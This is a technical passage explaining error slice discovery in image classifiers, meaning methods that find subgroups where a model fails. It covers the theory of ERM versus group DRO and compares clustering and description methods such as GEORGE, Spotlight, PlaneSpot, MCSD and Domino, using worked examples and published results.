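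For the chest X-rays, Z₁ could be the presence of a drain and Z₂ a collapsed lung, with Y = Z₂. Under the model, a collapsed lung would then look the same whether or not the patient has a drain. This is doubtful because the drain is there to re-expand the lung.

Their Example 3.1 has this two-attribute structure. The label depends only on Z₂, while Z₁ splits each superclass into a common subclass with share 1 − α and a rare one with share α. Each subclass forms a Gaussian cloud in feature space. They compare ERM with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the highest group loss instead of the average loss. As α goes to 0, ERM's worst-subclass accuracy is O(α) (at most a constant times α), so it also goes to 0, while group DRO's is 1 − O(α), which approaches 100%.

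An invented case with four clouds shows how this can happen. The numbers in brackets are the centres of the clouds.

| Subclass | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Common | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) |
| Rare | (−2, 1) | (2, −1) |

At all four cloud centres, the sign of the second coordinate, v₂, matches the label. The first coordinate, v₁, is larger in magnitude, but its sign matches the label only for the common subclasses. When α is tiny, almost all of the average loss comes from the common clouds, and the best linear score for those is proportional to 2v₁ + v₂. At the centre of the rare positive cloud, this score is −4 + 1 = −3, so the model classifies it as negative. Group DRO instead minimises the loss of the worst-off group. A positive weight on v₁ helps the common subclasses and hurts the rare ones by the same amount, and a negative weight does the reverse. The worst-off group therefore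 does best when that weight is zero, which puts all four centres on the correct side. If each cloud has a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction, ERM gets practically every rare case wrong and group DRO gets more than 99.9% of them right.

The result holds for linear models trained with a regularised logistic loss (a standard classification loss plus a penalty on large weights) and for a family of distributions chosen to produce the effect. Without the penalty, training in the four-cloud case could keep increasing the weights until even the rare clouds' tiny share of the loss affected the boundary, which would end up roughly where group DRO puts it. The clouds also have to become better separated as α shrinks. Group DRO's objective doesn't contain α, so with fixed Gaussian clouds its accuracy would stay at some constant below 100%.

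Example 3.1 therefore proves that ERM can fail almost completely on a rare subclass that another training method would handle, but it doesn't show how much accuracy an ordinary network will lose on one. The CIFAR-100 network trained without three quarters of the dolphin images still classified 64% of dolphins correctly.

### Hardness and imbalance

Sohoni and colleagues distinguish two causes of poor performance on the worst subclass. Inherent hardness is the lowest worst-subclass error that any model of the given type can reach. Imbalance accounts for the additional error that arises because ERM minimises average loss. Reweighting the subclasses can remove only the error due to imbalance.

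In the four-cloud example, nearly all the error comes from imbalance, and group DRO removes it. The hip X-rays with the faint line illustrate hardness. If a developer gives the fracture five times the weight of a healthy hip, the model's output for all five images rises from 0.2 to 5/9, or 0.56, so it catches the one real fracture but raises four false alarms. That may well be worthwhile in a hospital, but the model is no better at telling the images apart. A sharper image or a different kind of scan might make them easier to distinguish, so hardness depends on the input and the type of model as well as on the disease.

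Giving extra weight to a mislabelled subclass makes the model reproduce the wrong labels more closely, so the labels have to be corrected before the subclass is upweighted.

### What a gap implies about the model's features

Slice discovery often uses the features that a trained network computes just before its final decision. Sohoni and colleagues argue that if a model is much more accurate on one subclass than on another in the same superclass, the two must be somewhat separated in that feature space.

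Suppose the subclasses are equally large and the model's accuracy is a on one and b on the other, with a > b. The network's decision boundary divides the feature space into a region where it classifies members of this superclass correctly and a region where it doesn't. Now guess that every case in the correct region belongs to the easier subclass and every other case to the harder one. This guess is right for a share a of the easier subclass and 1 − b of the harder one, so its accuracy is

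½ + (a − b)/2.

A gap of 30 points gives 65%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The two subclasses must therefore have different distributions of features.

The guarantee is weaker when one subclass is rare. Suppose the easier subclass makes up 90% of the cases, and the model is 95% accurate on it and 65% accurate on the harder one. The same guess is then right 89% of the time, slightly less often than always guessing the common subclass, which is right 90% of the time. The errors are still informative, since 44% of them come from the rare subclass, which makes up only 10% of the cases.

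Even two subclasses of equal size can differ widely in accuracy without forming distinct clusters. Suppose the features of each subclass follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred 2 units from the decision boundary for one subclass and 0.5 units for the other, both on the correct side. The accuracies are 97.7% and 69.1%, a gap of nearly 29 points. But the centres are only 1.5 standard deviations apart, and two equally large bell curves of the same width merge into a single hump unless their centres are more than 2 standard deviations apart. A clustering algorithm would therefore find no dip in density where it could divide them. It is also possible for two subclasses to form distinct clusters and have the same accuracy.

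Jones and colleagues froze their trained disease classifiers and retrained only the final layer to predict the patient's group. For models trained on mislabelled data, the group was easier to predict from the features when it was easier to predict from the images. For models trained on the original labels, they found no significant association. These results provide some evidence that a network retains information about a group when doing so helps reduce its training loss. However, the retrained layer learned from group labels, which a clustering algorithm doesn't have. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the features of their MURA network, the clusters did not meaningfully separate the degenerative cases, even though the model performed poorly on them.

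## Finding slices by clustering embeddings

Most slice discovery methods for images follow the same basic steps. A neural network turns each example into an embedding, which many methods then reduce to a few numbers. An algorithm groups examples that lie close together and ranks the groups by the model's error on them. A person then looks through the worst groups and tries to name what the examples in each group share. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compares methods by where the embedding comes from, how they reduce it and what kind of model defines the groups.

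Several methods run the pipeline on each class separately, so when a cluster of collapsed-lung images has a high error rate, all of its errors are misses rather than a mix of misses and false alarms.

### K-means on a classifier's features

K-means is one of the simplest clustering algorithms. It assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The user chooses k.

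Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means on the features that their X-ray classifiers compute just before softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. They clustered all the test images in one superclass with k set to 2, 3, 4 and 5. For each k, they considered only clusters of more than 100 images and picked the two whose error rates differed most. Of the resulting pairs, they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart.

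| Superclass | Subclass | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share of superclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXR14 pneumothorax | Drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| MURA abnormal | Metal hardware | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| MURA abnormal | Degenerative disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

On the chest X-rays, 83% of the high-error cluster had no drain, compared with 20% of the superclass. An auditor comparing the two clusters would probably notice the drains. Judging from the AUCs, the true share of cases with drains may be closer to 60%, but the high-error cluster would still stand out.

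On MURA, the two clusters had almost the same mix of subclasses, and both contained far fewer degenerative cases than the superclass as a whole. If the 43% holds for these test images, most of the degenerative cases were in clusters that the procedure didn't return. The selection rule may partly explain this, because its last step prioritises distance between centres over a difference in error.

### Why k-means misses small clusters

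Sohoni and colleagues first tried k-means and Gaussian mixtures. A Gaussian mixture describes the data as several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, spread and share of the points. They inspected the results and found that both methods often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. This is a serious problem for slice discovery because a small cluster is often a rare subclass on which the model does badly.

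K-means can fail to give a small group its own cluster because it minimises the total squared distance from points to their cluster centres, and a few points contribute little to that total. Suppose that 950 points form a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1, and 50 points form a similar cloud whose centre is 4 units away. With k = 2, giving the small cloud its own cluster lowers the total by 50 × 950 / 1,000 × 4² = 760 compared with using a single cluster. Cutting through the large cloud, so that about 270 of its points join the small one, lowers the total by about 960. The cut is therefore better by the k-means criterion, although only 50 of the 320 points in the resulting cluster come from the small cloud.

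A larger k makes it more likely that the small cloud gets its own cluster, but it also splits large clusters into meaningless fragments.

### GEORGE's clustering step

Sohoni and colleagues designed GEORGE to find small clusters without producing too many fragments. Its first stage has four steps.

1. Train a classifier on the superclass labels by ERM, and take the activations of its second-to-last layer as the embedding.
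2. Compress the embedding to one or two numbers. The usual tool is UMAP, which places points in a few dimensions so that near neighbours stay near each other.
3. Within each superclass, fit Gaussian mixtures with 2 to 10 clusters and keep the one with the best silhouette score.
4. Split every cluster into five. Keep a piece as a new cluster only if it has a better silhouette score than the same points had before, and if it is larger than a small minimum size.

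The silhouette score measures how well a point fits its cluster. If a is the point's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b). It is close to 1 for a point deep inside a well-separated cluster and negative for a point closer to another cluster. The fourth step is called over-clustering, and the silhouette test filters out the fragments.

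The second stage of GEORGE retrains the classifier with the clusters as groups.

Sohoni and colleagues tested the clustering on four datasets with known subclasses. U-MNIST contains handwritten digits that the classifier sorts into "below five" and "five or above", and 95% of the eights are missing. Waterbirds contains land birds and water birds, 95% of them on the matching background. ISIC contains benign and malignant skin lesions, and about half of the benign images include a brightly coloured patch. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities in which the classifier must recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men.

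Precision here is the share of a cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that falls in the cluster. The table lists precision and recall thresholds and the share of training runs in which the best-matching cluster exceeded them.

| Dataset | Subclass | Share of superclass | Runs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-MNIST | Eights | 1.2% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
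| Waterbirds | Water birds on land | 5% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water | 5% | 100% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| ISIC | No patch | 48% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| ISIC | Needed a biopsy | 23% | 70% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 6% | 100% | 0.14 | 0.88 |

Recall is high, but some of the clusters consist mostly of examples from outside the group they are matched to. The cluster for blond men has a recall of 0.88 but a precision of only 0.14, and it holds about 38% of all blond people in the data. Someone who looked at 20 random faces from it would see about three men and would be unlikely to identify blond men as the problem.

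The compression step probably explains much of this. For Waterbirds and CelebA, the silhouette score was better for an alternative to UMAP that keeps only one number per example, the "loss component", the part of the embedding perpendicular to the decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that clustering on this number essentially picks out the examples the classifier got wrong or nearly wrong. This works as a crude heuristic when a rare subclass accounts for many of the errors, but it does little to make the groups coherent because it sorts examples by how badly the model did.

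With UMAP, GEORGE found some subclasses that the superclass labels did not indicate. On ISIC, the images without a patch often split into two clusters. In 70% of runs, at least 77% of the images in one of these clusters showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. The classifier's AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 on the biopsied lesions, which doctors also found harder to diagnose. In 60% of runs on U-MNIST, the sevens split into two styles of handwriting. Accuracy was below 90% on a small cluster of mostly sevens with a crossbar.

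A developer without subclass labels can also use the accuracy on the worst cluster to estimate the accuracy on the worst subclass. The ERM classifiers give these results:

| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Worst cluster | Worst subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| CelebA | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| U-MNIST | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the model does very poorly on the worst cluster, but not as poorly as on the worst subclass, as expected when a cluster mixes the failing subclass with easier cases. On U-MNIST, the model does worse on the worst cluster than on any digit as a whole because of the crossed sevens.

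### Spotlight

GEORGE divides up the whole dataset, including the parts where the model does well. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search only for a region of the embedding where the loss is high. Let xᵢ be the embedding of example i and ℓᵢ its loss. A spotlight with centre μ and precision τ gives the example the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0).

The weight is 1 at the centre, 0.75 halfway to the edge, and 0 at a distance of 1/√τ or more. The method moves and resizes the spotlight to

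maximise Σᵢ (kᵢ / Σⱼ kⱼ) ℓᵢ, subject to Σᵢ kᵢ ≥ S.

The method maximises the weighted average loss while keeping the spotlight's total weight at or above a minimum, S. Without this constraint, the best spotlight would shrink to the single example with the highest loss. If S is 2% of a set of 50,000 images, the weights must add up to at least 1,000, so the spotlight has to cover at least that many images.

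d'Eon and colleagues tried values of S from 0.1% to 10% of the data. The smallest spotlights were too selective to show any pattern and the largest took in too much, so they settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. The search begins with a spotlight over the whole dataset and gradually allows it to tighten, which took less than a minute per spotlight. To find another region, the method multiplies each loss by 1 − kᵢ/maxⱼ kⱼ and searches again. An example at the centre of the first spotlight then counts for almost nothing.

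The method needs only embeddings and losses, so it also works for tasks such as predicting film ratings. It can also group examples from different classes. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one spotlight contained many kinds of tools and another contained many breeds of dog, which the classifier had trouble telling apart. Methods that cluster within a class can't put confusions like this in a single group.

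Five successive spotlights on a classifier that predicts perceived gender from face photographs picked out faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The images within each of GEORGE's clusters on the same classifier had little in common except their label. On Amazon reviews, the first spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, which a sentiment classifier trained on English treated as negative. Nearly all the individual reviews with the highest loss were mislabelled, such as complaints with four- or five-star ratings. Averaging the loss over a region makes such scattered label errors less prominent.

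The results on chest X-rays were less clear. The spotlights found images with the letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but both kinds were also easy to notice among the highest-loss images. d'Eon and colleagues had no radiologist to examine the other groups, and they suspect that the small training set may have produced a less meaningful embedding.

They also compared the spotlights with a Gaussian mixture of 20 or 50 clusters. On three of four datasets, the first spotlight had a higher average loss than any cluster. On the fourth, the Amazon reviews, two clusters had a higher loss but contained fewer examples. This comparison measures only underperformance. The evidence for coherence is the researchers' own reading of the images and of the words that were unusually common in each group of reviews.

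### PlaneSpot

Plumb and colleagues argue that clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions, and that earlier work paid little attention to this. Their method, PlaneSpot, clusters a two-dimensional map of the classifier's features.

PlaneSpot extracts features from the classifier's second-to-last layer for all the images of one class. It compresses these to two coordinates with scvis, a tool first used to identify cell types, where the interesting groups can also be small. It rescales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and adds a third, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight w. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to the three coordinates, choosing the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalises extra clusters.

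The weight w controls how much the model's performance affects the grouping. At w = 0, the clusters depend only on position in the map. As w grows, they depend more on confidence, and the method moves closer to sorting the images by how wrong the classifier was.

PlaneSpot ranks its clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster of 10 images that the model gets all wrong scores 1 × 10 = 10. A cluster of 100 images with 40 errors ranks higher, at 0.4 × 40 = 16, and a cluster of 1,000 images with 60 errors ranks lower, at 0.06 × 60 = 3.6. The ranking therefore favours clusters with both a high error rate and enough errors to be worth reviewing.

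### Decision trees and linear models

Other methods find regions of the embedding without clustering. Barlow, the method in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), fits a decision tree to features from a robust ResNet-50, a network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input. In the published examples, each tree has a depth of one, so it splits the images by whether a single feature is above a threshold. Barlow reports the error rate on the more important side of the split and the share of all errors that falls there. Because one feature defines the group, a person can look at the images that activate it most and at heatmaps of the relevant regions, which helps them name the group. The researchers analysed ImageNet's training images instead of its validation images because the larger set contained more failures. Multiaccuracy auditing,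 which Kim, Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019 to correct unfair classifiers, can also find slices. In the comparison by Plumb and colleagues, it fits a linear model to embeddings from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. A linear model can only separate one side of the embedding from the other, so it can't isolate a group of errors in the middle as Spotlight can.

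### Measuring coherence with a neighbour graph

These methods all rely on the assumption that nearby points share a concept, but none measures how coherent a slice is. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (AAAI 2026) proposes a measure of coherence that requires no slice labels, and an algorithm that maximises it.

The measure starts from a graph that links each example to its k nearest neighbours in an embedding. Let qᵢⱼ be 1 if example j is among the k nearest neighbours of example i, and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice S is

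MC(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ qᵢⱼ, summed over all i and j in S.

The experiments use k = 10, so a slice's compactness is the average number of a member's ten nearest neighbours that also belong to the slice. A random slice containing 5% of the data would score about 0.5 out of a possible 10. Larger slices tend to score higher because they include more of each point's neighbours, so a fair comparison needs slices of equal size.

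The argument for using neighbours is that high-dimensional data tends to lie near a lower-dimensional surface, or manifold, which may be curved. Two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, and a chain of nearest neighbours follows the surface better than a straight line does. To test this, the researchers compared broad groups in CelebA, such as blond people, with narrower groups inside them, such as blond men, which should be more coherent. Compactness was higher for the narrower group in every comparison. Variance, the spread of points around their average, should have been lower, but it was 39.6 for blond men and 36.2 for blond people.

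The algorithm, MCSD, gives each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and solves

maximise Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn.

The first term rewards high loss, the second rewards links within the slice, and λ sets the balance between them. The slice may contain at most a share α of the n examples, where α was 5% for small validation sets and 1% for large ones. The second term also rewards separation from the rest of the data, because every example has exactly ten links to its neighbours and each link that stays inside the slice is one fewer that leads out. To find another slice, the user removes the first and runs the algorithm again.

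The effect of λ is visible on the blond faces in CelebA, where the classifier's overall accuracy was 76.4%. The researchers found a slice in the validation data, trained a small network to recognise its members, and used that network to pick out the matching test images.

| λ | Accuracy on the test slice | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 2.94 |
| 0.8 | 18.1% | 3.71 |
| 2.0 | 33.8% | 8.09 |
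| 3.0 | 45.1% | 7.99 |

At λ = 0, the algorithm takes the examples with the highest loss. With a small λ, which adds a little coherence, the classifier does worse on the test slice, probably because a group with something in common is easier to recognise in new data. With a larger λ, the slice is much more compact but includes more images that the classifier gets right.

### What the compactness experiments found

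The researchers applied MCSD to photographs, chest X-rays (CheXpert), road scenes in which a model has to locate objects (BDD100K), and online comments that a model sorts into toxic and non-toxic (CivilComments). The scores are accuracies except on BDD100K, where they are average precision, a standard measure for object detection.

| Data | Overall score | Score on slice | What the sampled members share |
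|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond | 76.4% | 33.8% | Men |
| CelebA, not blond | 98.2% | 75.7% | Women in a vintage style |
| CheXpert, ill | 45.5% | 31.5% | Frontal view |
| CheXpert, healthy | 91.0% | 63.3% | Left lateral view |
| BDD100K, pedestrians | 71.4% | 53.8% | Night |
| BDD100K, traffic lights | 69.2% | 57.3% | Night |
| CivilComments, toxic | 61.2% | 25.2% | Positive attitude to minorities |

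The driving result is plausible because objects are harder to see at night, and a developer can act on it. "Frontal view" is less informative, because frontal chest X-rays are the usual kind. The slice contains at most 5% of the images, so the view alone probably doesn't explain why the model fails on these patients. For the toxic comments, the researchers asked ChatGPT to describe how a sample from the slice differed from other toxic comments, then checked the description against the comments.

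MCSD's slices were more compact than those of Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot in every comparison, but MCSD is the only one of the four methods that maximises compactness. Spotlight sometimes found a slice on which the classifier was less accurate than on MCSD's. In Spotlight's CheXpert slice, for example, the classifier was right on only 19.5% of the ill patients.

A benchmark with planted slices provides more independent evidence. On it, MCSD's precision-at-10 ranged from 47% to 61% across three types of slice, compared with 36% to 52% for Domino, which came second on each type. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* also argues that compactness can replace slice labels, because ranking the four methods by compactness gave nearly the same order as ranking them by precision. But on correlation slices, Spotlight's slices were more compact than Domino's and less precise. Agreement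 across four methods is modest support for using compactness to judge a single slice whose true members are unknown.

### The model's own embedding or an outside one

Spotlight, PlaneSpot, the standard form of GEORGE, and k-means in the X-ray study all use features from the classifier being examined. Domino and MCSD use features from CLIP, a separate network trained on images paired with text.

When a classifier's accuracy differs widely between two subclasses of a superclass, its features must also differ between them. An embedding from another network may not capture a difference that matters for this task.

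A classifier may not retain information that doesn't help it predict its labels, even if a person would need that information to name a slice. In the extreme case where the features contain only the classifier's score, blond men and blond women whom it mistakes for dark-haired people lie in the same place, and no algorithm can separate them by sex. d'Eon and colleagues raise a similar concern about Waterbirds. The features of a classifier that relies on backgrounds would mostly describe backgrounds, so no spotlight could pick out a group with a very different mix of birds. They warn that a biased embedding could hide an important problem and give the developer a false sense of security.

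Sohoni and colleagues tested the choice of features by replacing GEORGE's with BiT embeddings, which come from a network trained on a very large image collection. On CelebA, the precision of the cluster for blond men rose from 0.14 to 0.93, while its recall fell from 0.88 to 0.68. Part of this gain may come from retaining more information, because they clustered all 2,048 numbers of the BiT embedding but only the loss component of the classifier's embedding. On the other three datasets, BiT recovered the failing subclasses less well. The eights in U-MNIST, for example, never formed their own cluster.

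A classifier's architecture also affects what its features retain. In U-MNIST, the labels record only whether a digit is below five. A simple convolutional network, a design suited to images, still separated the individual digits well, but a network with only fully connected layers separated them much less.

The choice among outside networks mattered less in the one comparison available. MCSD found blond-hair slices with accuracies of 29% to 34% using each of three embeddings, two from versions of CLIP and one from a network trained on ImageNet's labels. The test used ordinary photographs of faces, so the result may not hold for X-rays or other specialised images.

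The silhouette score is not a reliable way to choose an embedding. Clusters of BiT embeddings scored much lower than clusters of the classifier's own embeddings on every dataset, including CelebA, where BiT was far better at isolating blond men. The score measures how well the clusters are separated, which may be unrelated to the subclass the model gets wrong. Sohoni and colleagues suggest choosing the embedding with a small validation set that has subclass labels, if one is available.

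## How Domino finds and describes slices

Most clustering methods leave a person to work out what the members of a slice have in common. Domino, from Eyuboglu and colleagues, was the first slice discovery method to also propose a description of each slice. It embeds the validation images in a space that also holds text, groups them with a mixture model that accounts for the classifier's mistakes, and finds the phrase that best matches each group. Domino needs only predictions from the classifier, so it also works on models available only through an online service.

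### Embedding images alongside text

For ordinary photographs, Domino uses CLIP, the network trained on images paired with text. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce lists of the same length. During training it takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every text. Let vᵢ be the embedding of image i and tⱼ the embedding of text j, both scaled to length 1. The loss for image i is

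−log [ exp(vᵢ·tᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·tⱼ / τ) ].

The dot product vᵢ·tⱼ is larger when the embeddings point in more similar directions, and the temperature τ controls how much small differences matter. The fraction in brackets is the probability that CLIP assigns to the correct text out of the N in the batch. Training also applies the same loss in reverse, from each text to the images. Minimizing the total loss moves each image's embedding towards that of its own text and away from those of the other texts.

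The image encoder can lower this loss only by recording whatever distinguishes one caption from another. If captions often mention racing cars, placing images of racing cars close together and near those words helps lower the loss. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore expect groups in a cross-modal embedding to match concepts that people have words for.

They also expect CLIP to represent X-rays poorly, so they trained separate embeddings for medical data.

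| Embedding | Training data | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Images and text from the web | 400 million |
| ConVIRT and MIMIC-CLIP | Chest X-rays and radiologists' reports | 89,651 |
| EEG-CLIP | 12-second recordings of brain activity and neurologists' reports | 6,254 |

The two X-ray embeddings use the same training data but different training procedures. None of the patients in that data appear in the images that Domino later searches. EEG-CLIP's training loss is nine tenths contrastive and one tenth seizure detection, so similarity in its embedding space isn't learned from the reports alone. Seizure detection is also the task of the classifiers that Domino examines using EEG-CLIP.

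Only the training of the embedding requires paired text. The images that Domino searches need labels and predictions but no captions.

### The error-aware mixture model

An ordinary Gaussian mixture groups images by their embeddings, without using the classifier's output. Eyuboglu and colleagues first tried adding each image's loss to its embedding as one more number before clustering. This often failed to find error slices, probably because the other numbers outweighed the loss. Domino instead gives each cluster, or component, its own distributions over labels and predictions.

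| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| zᵢ, yᵢ, ŷᵢ | Embedding, true label and predicted label of image i |
| πⱼ | Weight of component j, its share of the data |
| N(z; μⱼ, Vⱼ) | Gaussian density of component j, with centre μⱼ and covariance Vⱼ |
| pⱼ(y) | Probability of true label y in component j |
| qⱼ(ŷ) | Probability of predicted label ŷ in component j |
| γ | Weight on labels and predictions relative to the embedding |

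The model chooses these parameters, except γ, to maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ × N(zᵢ; μⱼ, Vⱼ) × pⱼ(yᵢ)^γ × qⱼ(ŷᵢ)^γ.

The user sets γ. At γ = 0 the last two factors equal 1, which leaves an ordinary Gaussian mixture. At γ = 1 the expression is the log-likelihood of the embeddings, labels and predictions together. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10 in their experiments, which in effect counts each label and prediction ten times.

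To keep the fitting manageable, Domino usually compresses the embedding to 128 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Each mixture component has a diagonal covariance, so it has a separate spread along each of the 128 directions but can't model correlations between them.

Multiplying the three densities assumes that the embedding, label and prediction are independent within a component. If a component contains both missed and correctly classified racing cars, the mixture model treats an image's embedding as unrelated to whether the classifier missed it. This assumption can't be exactly true, since the classifier computes its prediction from the image.

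The assumption does help in one way, by favoring components that separate images with different labels. Suppose that a component contains equal numbers of cars and other objects, all correctly classified. Half its labels and half its predictions are "car", so the mixture model gives a probability of ¼ to each combination of label and prediction, including the two kinds of error that never occur. With one component for the cars and another for the rest, each image's combination has a probability of ½ instead. All else being equal, the split doubles the likelihood of each image at γ = 1 and multiplies it by more than 500,000 at γ = 10.

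The model therefore tends to separate correct predictions from errors, and false alarms from misses. Spotlight can't make the second distinction, because a confident false alarm and an equally confident miss have the same loss.

### Fitting the model to four images

Domino fits the mixture by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The expectation step (E-step) computes the probability that each image belongs to each component:

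rᵢⱼ = πⱼ N(zᵢ; μⱼ, Vⱼ) pⱼ(yᵢ)^γ qⱼ(ŷᵢ)^γ / (the sum of the same product over all components).

The maximisation step (M-step) recomputes each component's parameters as averages over all the images, weighted by these probabilities. The two steps repeat until the fit stops improving or the algorithm reaches a set number of rounds.

An invented example with four photographs of cars shows what γ does. Suppose the embedding is a single number, low for views from outside a car and high for interiors. Two components have equal weights, centres at 0 and 2, and a standard deviation of 1. The first component gives the prediction "car" a probability of 0.8, and the second gives it 0.2. Both give the true label "car" a probability of 1, so the label doesn't affect the calculation.

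For the image at 0.9, the Gaussian densities are proportional to 0.667 for the first component and 0.546 for the second. At γ = 0 its probability of belonging to the second component is 0.546 / (0.667 + 0.546) = 0.45. The classifier missed this car, so at γ = 1 the probability becomes

(0.546 × 0.8) / (0.667 × 0.2 + 0.546 × 0.8) = 0.77.

The same calculation for all four images gives these probabilities of belonging to the second component:

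| Position | Prediction | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Car | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | Not a car | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 1.1 | Car | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 2 | Not a car | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The two middle images lie close together, and at γ = 0 the mixture model gives them nearly the same component probabilities. The correctly classified image has a slightly higher probability of belonging to the second component. At γ = 1, the missed car's probabilities move closer to those of the other missed car, while the correctly classified image's probabilities move away from them.

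At γ = 1, the M-step moves the second component's centre from 2 to 1.44 and reduces its variance from 1 to 0.31. The component weights stay equal. The second component's probability of the prediction "not a car" rises from 0.80 to 0.87, which is the weighted share of its images that the classifier missed. These updates raise the probability of the missed car at 0.9 belonging to the second component from 0.77 to 0.83 in the next E-step. At γ = 0, the M-step would have lowered the component's probability of "not a car" to 0.67, because the E-step would have ignored the predictions.

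### Starting the fit and ranking the components

The result of expectation-maximisation depends on where it starts. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started from k-means clusters of the embeddings, the slices mixed errors with correct predictions. Domino instead starts from the confusion matrix, the table that sorts examples by true and predicted class. Each component begins with nearly all its weight on one cell of this table, plus a little random noise so that components in the same cell can diverge. With two classes and the usual 25 components, 12 start on errors (six on false alarms and six on misses).

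The mixture covers the whole dataset, so many components describe images that the classifier handles well. Domino returns the components with the largest gap between their label and prediction distributions, Σ |qⱼ(c) − pⱼ(c)| over all classes c. With two classes, if 90% of a component's images are cars but the classifier predicts "car" for only 30% of the images, the gap is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The published Domino code uses the largest single difference instead of the sum, which gives the same ranking when there are two classes.

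This ranking can differ from a ranking by error rate. A component made up of equal numbers of false alarms and misses has a gap of zero, even though every prediction in it is wrong. Starting from the confusion matrix makes such a component less likely, but the ranking would not flag one if it formed.

According to its documentation, Domino can also use the classifier's output probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions. A group of cars with an average output of 0.6 then has a noticeable gap between labels and outputs, even if the classifier gets every car right at a threshold of 0.5. The slice of car interiors from the ImageNet classifier, for example, consisted mostly of cars that the classifier missed or recognised with low confidence.

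### Describing a slice

Domino chooses its descriptions from a list of candidate phrases that the user must supply. For the celebrity photographs in CelebA, Eyuboglu and colleagues wrote about thirty templates, such as "a photo of a person" followed by two blanks. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, completed the templates in 100,000 ways, and the team kept the 10,000 phrases that BERT scored as most plausible. For ImageNet, they put each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia after "a photo of". For medical data, the candidates were 159,830 X-ray reports and 41,258 EEG reports.

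To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its images, weighted by their probability of belonging to it. From this average s it subtracts c, the average embedding of the slice's most common class. It then returns the phrase whose text embedding t has the largest dot product with the difference:

t·(s − c) = t·s − t·c.

A phrase scores well if it fits the slice better than it fits the class as a whole. Suppose one direction in the embedding stands for "car" and another for "interior". A slice of car interiors has an average embedding of (0.9, 0.3), and all cars together have an average of (0.9, 0.1). The phrase "car" has the embedding (1, 0), and "dashboard" has (0.6, 0.8). Without subtracting the class average, "car" scores 0.90 and "dashboard" scores 0.78, so Domino would return "car", which describes every car in the dataset. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.2), which gives "car"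 a score of 0 and "dashboard" a score of 0.16.

The subtraction also helps because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the shared space. *Mind the Gap* (2022) measured a distance of 0.82 between the centres of these regions, in a space where every embedding has length 1. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the separation to the contrastive loss in a high-dimensional space, whereas *Mind the Gap* also attributes it to the networks' random starting weights. With the regions separated, some phrases may score well with every image just because they lie nearer the image region. Domino cancels any offset that all images share when it subtracts one image average from another.

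But the difference describes how the slice departs from its class, so it can misdescribe what the slice contains. In an example from *CB-SLICE*, a classifier predicted sex from CelebA photographs, and Domino's description step returned "man" for a slice of women whom the classifier had misclassified as men. *CB-SLICE* treats this as an incorrect explanation caused by relying on an outside model. The subtraction may also have contributed, because if these women's CLIP embeddings are less like the average for women, subtracting that average could leave a direction that points towards "man".

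Slices defined by something missing are also hard to describe. If a slice contains collapsed lungs without a chest drain, the difference points away from drains, so the best-matching reports may not mention drains at all. A reader could easily overlook that omission.

Domino always returns the highest-scoring phrase, even if no phrase on the list fits. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) ran it on six ImageNet categories for two classifiers. With phrases from BERT, 61.6% of the descriptions were nonsensical or did not mention the category. One was "a photo of setup by banana". When they replaced the phrase list with a model that writes captions, the share fell to 33.3%.

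Wrong descriptions can also sound plausible. In tests on bird photographs, *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) found that Domino described one slice with "coast guards", although none of the images showed coast guards. On a set of faces where the errors depended on race, Domino's descriptions never mentioned race. Users therefore have to check the descriptions against the images.

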